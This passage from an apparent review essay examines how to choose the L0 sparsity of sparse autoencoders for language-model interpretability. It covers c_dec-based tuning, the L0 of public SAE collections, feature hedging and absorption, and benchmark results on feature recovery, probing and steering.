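The basic procedure is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values, plot c_dec against L0, and choose the L0 at the elbow. This takes a lot of compute because every point on the plot is a separate training run, and the L0 chosen for one layer or width may not suit another.

If L0 changes during training, it should start high and decrease. On the 50-feature data, starting at an L0 of 2 caused lasting damage, but starting at 20 did not.

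Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this finding in a method that adjusts L0 automatically in a single run. Every 100 training steps, it works out how much c_dec has changed since L0 last moved:

slope = (change in c_dec) / (change in L0)

A standard optimiser then moves L0 in the direction that should lower c_dec. Because c_dec is noisy, the method averages it over the last 10 training steps. It also adjusts the slope by 10% of the slope's magnitude, which is meant to nudge L0 downwards where the curve is flat. The printed formula subtracts this 10%, which would push L0 slightly upwards under ordinary gradient descent, so the sign may be a mistake.

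The method worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The curve is nearly flat just above the correct L0, and c_dec takes many steps to respond to a change, so L0 can easily drop past the correct value, which may do permanent damage. The researcher also has to choose the starting L0, the learning rate, the size of the nudge, and the smallest and largest changes allowed, and the results depended heavily on these settings.

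Another option is the method described earlier, which combines two reconstruction losses, one with an L0 below the true value and one with an L0 above it. It worked on the 20-feature data when the high-L0 loss had much more weight. Researchers wouldn't need to know the exact L0, but they would need a rough estimate to choose values on either side of it, and they would have to find a suitable weight.

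JumpReLU may make L0 easier to choose. On the 50-feature data, a wide range of sparsity coefficients gave an L0 close to 11, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to Anthropic's training recipe. On Gemma, however, different coefficients produced JumpReLU SAEs with a very wide range of L0 values, so researchers can't rely on an arbitrary coefficient to give a suitable L0.

Two earlier methods choose L0 without c_dec. One is Minimum Description Length (MDL) SAEs, which Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed in 2024. It treats an SAE as a way of compressing activations and uses information theory to choose both its width and its L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this works only for comparing SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. If the width is fixed, changing L0 also changes the error, so the method can't choose between values of L0.

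Approximate Feature Activation (AFA) SAEs, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025, set the number of latents separately for each input. The method is based on the assumption that features are as close to perpendicular as possible, which means the squared strengths of the active features add up to roughly the squared length of the activation vector. For example, if the vector has length 5 and the strongest latents have activations of 4, 3 and 0.5, the SAE keeps the first two, since 4² + 3² = 5². According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, AFA SAEs seem to have a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical, and their loss has an extra setting that may affect the L0.

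### The L0 of public SAEs

Most researchers use SAEs that someone else has trained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected every L0 that the SAELens software library reported for SAEs also listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs. Most were below 100. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, they estimate that the correct L0 is about 200 to 250.

This is the basis for the paper's claim that most SAEs have too low an L0. The claim is plausible, but it applies an estimate from a few layers of small models to SAEs of many widths, trained on many models. A narrow SAE may need a lower L0, while an SAE trained on a larger model may need a higher one, since the model might represent more features at once.

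Two large SAE collections released since the first preprint have not moved to higher L0 values. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The target L0 is 10 or 100 for SAEs that cover every layer, and 10, 50 or 150 for a larger set at four layers of each model. Google's model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the part of the collection for one of the 4-billion-parameter models, recommends the "medium" setting (an L0 of 30 to 60) for most tasks.

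McDougall and colleagues also penalise the squared difference between L0 and the chosen target during training, which pushes L0 towards the target from either side. Any tendency of JumpReLU SAEs to settle near the true L0 would have to overcome this penalty. For SAEs that span several layers, the researchers start with a high L0 and lower it over 50,000 steps, but they do this to keep training stable.

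*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. All of these SAEs have an L0 of 50 or 100. Chanin also trained SAEs at an L0 of 50 and 100 for part of his audit, on the same layer of Gemma-2-2b for which he and Garriga-Alonso had recommended 200 to 250. But he was testing benchmarks there, not trying to find the best features.

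The correct L0 for the Gemma 3 and Qwen models could differ from that for Gemma-2-2b. Anyone could calculate c_dec from the decoder weights alone for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with L0s of 10, 50 and 150. If c_dec were still falling steeply at 150, that would suggest that all three L0s are too low.

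## How the result fits with other SAE failures

Researchers had found other problems with sparse autoencoders before anyone studied L0 closely. Two of them, feature hedging and feature absorption, also produce latents that mix features, so they are easy to confuse with the effects of a wrong L0. They have different causes, and a change that reduces one can make another worse.

### Hedging, absorption and the wrong L0

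In feature hedging, an SAE with too few latents mixes part of a missing feature into the latent for a correlated one. In one version of their single-latent experiment, Chanin and colleagues used a second feature that fired only when the first did, and only a fifth of those times. The latent learned the first feature plus about a quarter as much of the second.

Something similar seems to happen in language models. Chanin and colleagues took an SAE for Gemma-2-2b with 8,192 latents, added one more, and continued training. The new latent responded to CSS scripts, which set the style of a web page. Among the original latents, the one that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to such scripts.

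Absorption happens when one feature fires only if a more general one does. For example, "short" starts with S, so an accurate SAE would fire two latents on it, one for the word and one for "starts with S". But an SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent inactive.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b. The SAE's main "starts with S" latent fired on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". The "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from it. They also reproduced absorption with four synthetic features, one of which fired only alongside another. By a simple calculation, absorption there reduces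 the average number of active latents from 0.40 to 0.35 while the reconstruction stays perfect.

| Failure | Cause | What the SAE learns | Gets worse when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Too few latents | Latents that contain part of a feature with no latent of its own | The SAE is narrower |
| Absorption | Pressure to use few latents, with hierarchical features | A general latent with gaps, and specific latents that contain the general feature | The SAE is wider or its L0 is lower |
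| L0 too low | Too few latents can fire at once | Latents that contain parts of many correlated features | L0 falls further |
| L0 too high | Many dictionaries reconstruct equally well | Mixtures with no consistent pattern | L0 rises further |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider mixing at low L0 a version of hedging, because in both cases the SAE uses correlations to make up for a shortage. But in hedging the missing feature has no latent, while at low L0 it may well have one that the SAE can't always fire without exceeding the L0 limit.

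This difference may explain a result that seems to conflict with *Sparse but Wrong*. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding 64 latents to an SAE, training it further, and comparing how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones with how far they moved along random directions. Narrow SAEs hedged much more than wide ones, and even SAEs with 65,536 latents hedged a little. Changing L0 between about 5 and 200 had a minor effect on hedging. But this test detects only the mixing of features that the new latents pick up. If a low L0 mixes features that already have latents, adding more latents may leave most of that mixing in place.

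Absorption also depends on L0. *A is for Absorption* found more of it at lower L0 in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. This makes sense because when few latents can fire, absorption frees one for another feature. The exact rates are less certain. They depend on three thresholds set by hand and come with no estimate of false positives, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. *A is for Absorption* also says that its measure probably misses cases, since it counts absorption only if the general latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent clearly takes over.

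### Remedies that conflict

Training a wider SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the opposite problem. Their loss requires the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group, and so on up to the full SAE. This discourages absorption, because the smallest groups have no specific latents to fill gaps in the general ones. But each small group is in effect a very narrow SAE, so it hedges.

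Hedging adds some of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two so that they cancel out. On synthetic data with one general feature and three specific ones, the SAE was almost perfect when the inner group's loss had a quarter of the weight of the full loss. On Gemma-2-2b, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores, including sparse probing. They don't expect this to remove both problems, because the best balance can differ between latents.

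Correcting L0 may not involve such a trade-off. Chanin wrote in reply to a reader that wider SAEs make absorption much worse, but that getting L0 right for a given width should always improve things. The Gemma Scope results only partly support this. Raising an L0 that is too low should also reduce absorption, but lowering one that is too high could increase it.

The correct L0 doesn't necessarily prevent absorption either. If "short" and "starts with S" always fire at fixed strengths, an SAE with absorption can reconstruct every input perfectly and stay within the true L0, so learning the correct latents wouldn't lower the loss. When the strengths vary independently, one combined latent can't match both, and absorption increases the error. The 20-feature dataset described earlier had varying strengths for this reason, so it couldn't show how L0 and absorption interact.

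Hedging can remain even at the best L0 if the SAE is too narrow. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on their 50-feature data, the latents were cleanest near the expected L0 of 7.6 but still contained some of the rarer features. About 3.4 of the 11 features active on an average input had no latent of their own, and changing L0 could not fix that. SAEs for language models almost certainly have the same problem, since even very wide ones seem to miss features.

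### Does a real model have a correct L0?

In synthetic data, the correct L0 follows from a list of features that the researchers wrote, but a language model may have no such list. *A is for Absorption* cites work by Bussmann and colleagues, who trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first and split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". If Einstein can be represented as one feature or as several, the number of active features depends on the level of detail we choose.

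Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give a more direct reason for doubt. They compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialize their weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than L1 SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

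A wrong L0 could cause some of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. When L0 is too high, for example, many different dictionaries reconstruct equally well, and the seed may determine which one training reaches. Measuring how well seeds agree at each L0 would show whether agreement peaks near the L0 indicated by c_dec. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already trained SAEs with three seeds at each L0 for two of their layers, so they could test this without training new ones.

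In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) had already doubted that an ideal sparsity setting exists. Suppose that two features often occur together and a third is rare. A strong L1 penalty can favour a latent for the combination over a latent for the rare feature. A weaker penalty may bring the rare feature back but also allow less sparse, polysemantic latents. The 50-feature experiment shows that an ideal L0 can exist when the SAE has enough latents, but Till's objection is harder to dismiss when the SAE has too few.

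Tests on real models have also given different values for the best L0. *A is for Absorption* found that the latents for first letters in Gemma-2-2b were cleanest at an L0 of 25–50 in the first 13 layers and 50–100 in the last 13. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests pointed to about 200 for layers 5 and 12. The SAEs had different widths, and the first-letter test scored latents by when they fired, whereas the sparse probes Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used can set their own thresholds. *A is for Absorption* warns against reading an "optimal" L0 from its results, because they varied from letter to letter. If the best L0 differs between features, any single L0 for the whole SAE is a compromise.

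*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the best case for a definite set of features. They assume that a model builds every activation from a fixed list of M directions, using at most K at a time, and that the activations cover every combination of K features richly enough. They prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can then describe all the activations exactly using fewer than K directions at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K of them on some inputs.

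The theorem doesn't rule out a different dictionary with M directions and a larger K, which is consistent with the many solutions that SAEs find when L0 is too high. A second result is that an SAE too small to hold all M features should still recover the most common ones if its sparsity is set appropriately. But K in this theory is the maximum number of features that any input needs, while L0 is an average, so the theory supports a definite list of features more directly than it supports a single correct L0.

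Peng and colleagues tested the theory with SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-latent SAEs had matches in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of data shared 26–59% of their features. The theory also predicts that a general feature can disappear as an SAE gets wider and return at a greater width, and Peng and colleagues found cases of this.

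The 70% figure and the 30% from Paulo and Belrose come from different models and different comparisons, so they don't directly contradict each other. Common features may be stable across seeds while a large SAE's rarer ones vary. It isn't clear how well the results from embedding models apply to the token activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied.

Another objection is that some features aren't single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found concepts that language models represent in a circle. An SAE could cover a circle with a few latents that fire together or with many that fire one at a time, so it isn't obvious how many latents should fire.

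Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs fail even when every feature is linear. This is a good answer to the claim that non-linear features cause all SAE failures, but it doesn't show that a real model has a correct L0. They acknowledge that they studied only linear features and didn't examine unbalanced correlations, which may affect SAEs differently.

### Tests against a known L0

*SynthSAEBench* supports their reply with a much larger test. All of its 16,384 features are linear, and an average of 34 are active per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each value. They measured how closely the latents' directions matched the true features and how accurately each latent detected its feature, using F1 (1 is perfect) for detection.

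| SAE type | Reconstruction | Feature recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88 but falling at low L0 |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate, and almost identical to each other in F1 at an L0 of 20 and 25 |
| Matching pursuit | Best | Poor |
| Standard L1 | Poor (in a version with deeper hierarchies) | Poor (in the same version) |

The drop for Matryoshka SAEs seems to come from latents that almost stop firing, which a different training method could partly prevent. Across SAE types, a higher L0 made latents miss fewer cases of their features but fire more often when those features were absent. No SAE came close to detecting features perfectly at any L0, including values near 34.

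Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an L0 of 25 for their follow-up experiments because it seemed to suit most of the SAEs. Based on the 25-latent experiment, we would expect the best value to be below 34, since these SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features. A closer test would compare 25 with the average number of active features among the 4,096 most common.

They conclude that the bottleneck is in SAE architectures and training, not in the assumption that features are linear. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* attributes more of the problem to the objective, showing that sparse reconstruction can itself reward several failures, even without limits on the encoder, the optimiser or the amount of data. In its mathematical model, feature merging and splitting are fixed properties of the objective. Absorption and dependence on the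 seed arise in sequence, because each latent the SAE selects changes the error that remains for the others to reduce.

This fits the proofs in *Sparse but Wrong*, in which the loss also causes the mixing. If this explanation is right, a better optimiser alone won't solve the problem. The paper shows that an SAE can recover a feature's direction without recovering when it fires, or the reverse. Absorption is an example of the first case, since the general latent can have a perfect decoder direction and still fail to fire on "short".

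However, trained SAEs don't necessarily reach the global minimum for which theory predicts merging, as *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cautions. That paper reports how often SAEs recovered, merged or split known features in 3,300 training runs on synthetic data. Theorem F.2 in *Sparse but Wrong*, the general proof described earlier, is less affected by whether training reaches the global minimum because it concerns small changes near the correct SAE.

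### Weak results on practical tasks

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hoped to explain why SAEs often disappoint in practice. Their evidence is strongest for the task of detecting concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAEs did worse at this than linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the whole activation vector), even when the probes had very few training examples or the test data differed from the training data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed on the same benchmark that a very low L0 lowers an SAE's score.

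But they compared SAEs only with one another, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap to linear probes a better L0 would close. *SynthSAEBench* suggests much of it would remain. Linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 there, against about 0.88 for the best SAE at its best L0. The comparison favours the probes, because they learn from labelled examples of each feature and the SAEs don't. Hedging and absorption probably account for part of the difference, and Chanin and colleagues suspect both are among the main reasons for SAEs' poor performance.

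Researchers steer a model by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations, hoping to change its behaviour in a specific way. Wu and colleagues (2025) found in AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection, that SAEs did worse than simple baselines at both. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conjecture that a low L0 is partly responsible. Steering with a mixed latent would push the model towards several concepts at once, including combinations that never occur in training, such as a token that is a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. A latent may also contain the negative of a feature, which might not correspond to any concept.

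This is plausible, but *Sparse but Wrong* has no steering experiments, and *SynthSAEBench* measures only reconstruction, recovery and detection. A direct test would be to steer the same model with SAEs that differ only in L0. If the conjecture is right, steering should improve as L0 rises towards the value estimated from c_dec and probing.

It is even less clear whether L0 affected the results that led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to deprioritize SAE research in March 2025. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the team's tests with SAEs trained at a range of L0 values and compare the best ones with the same baselines.
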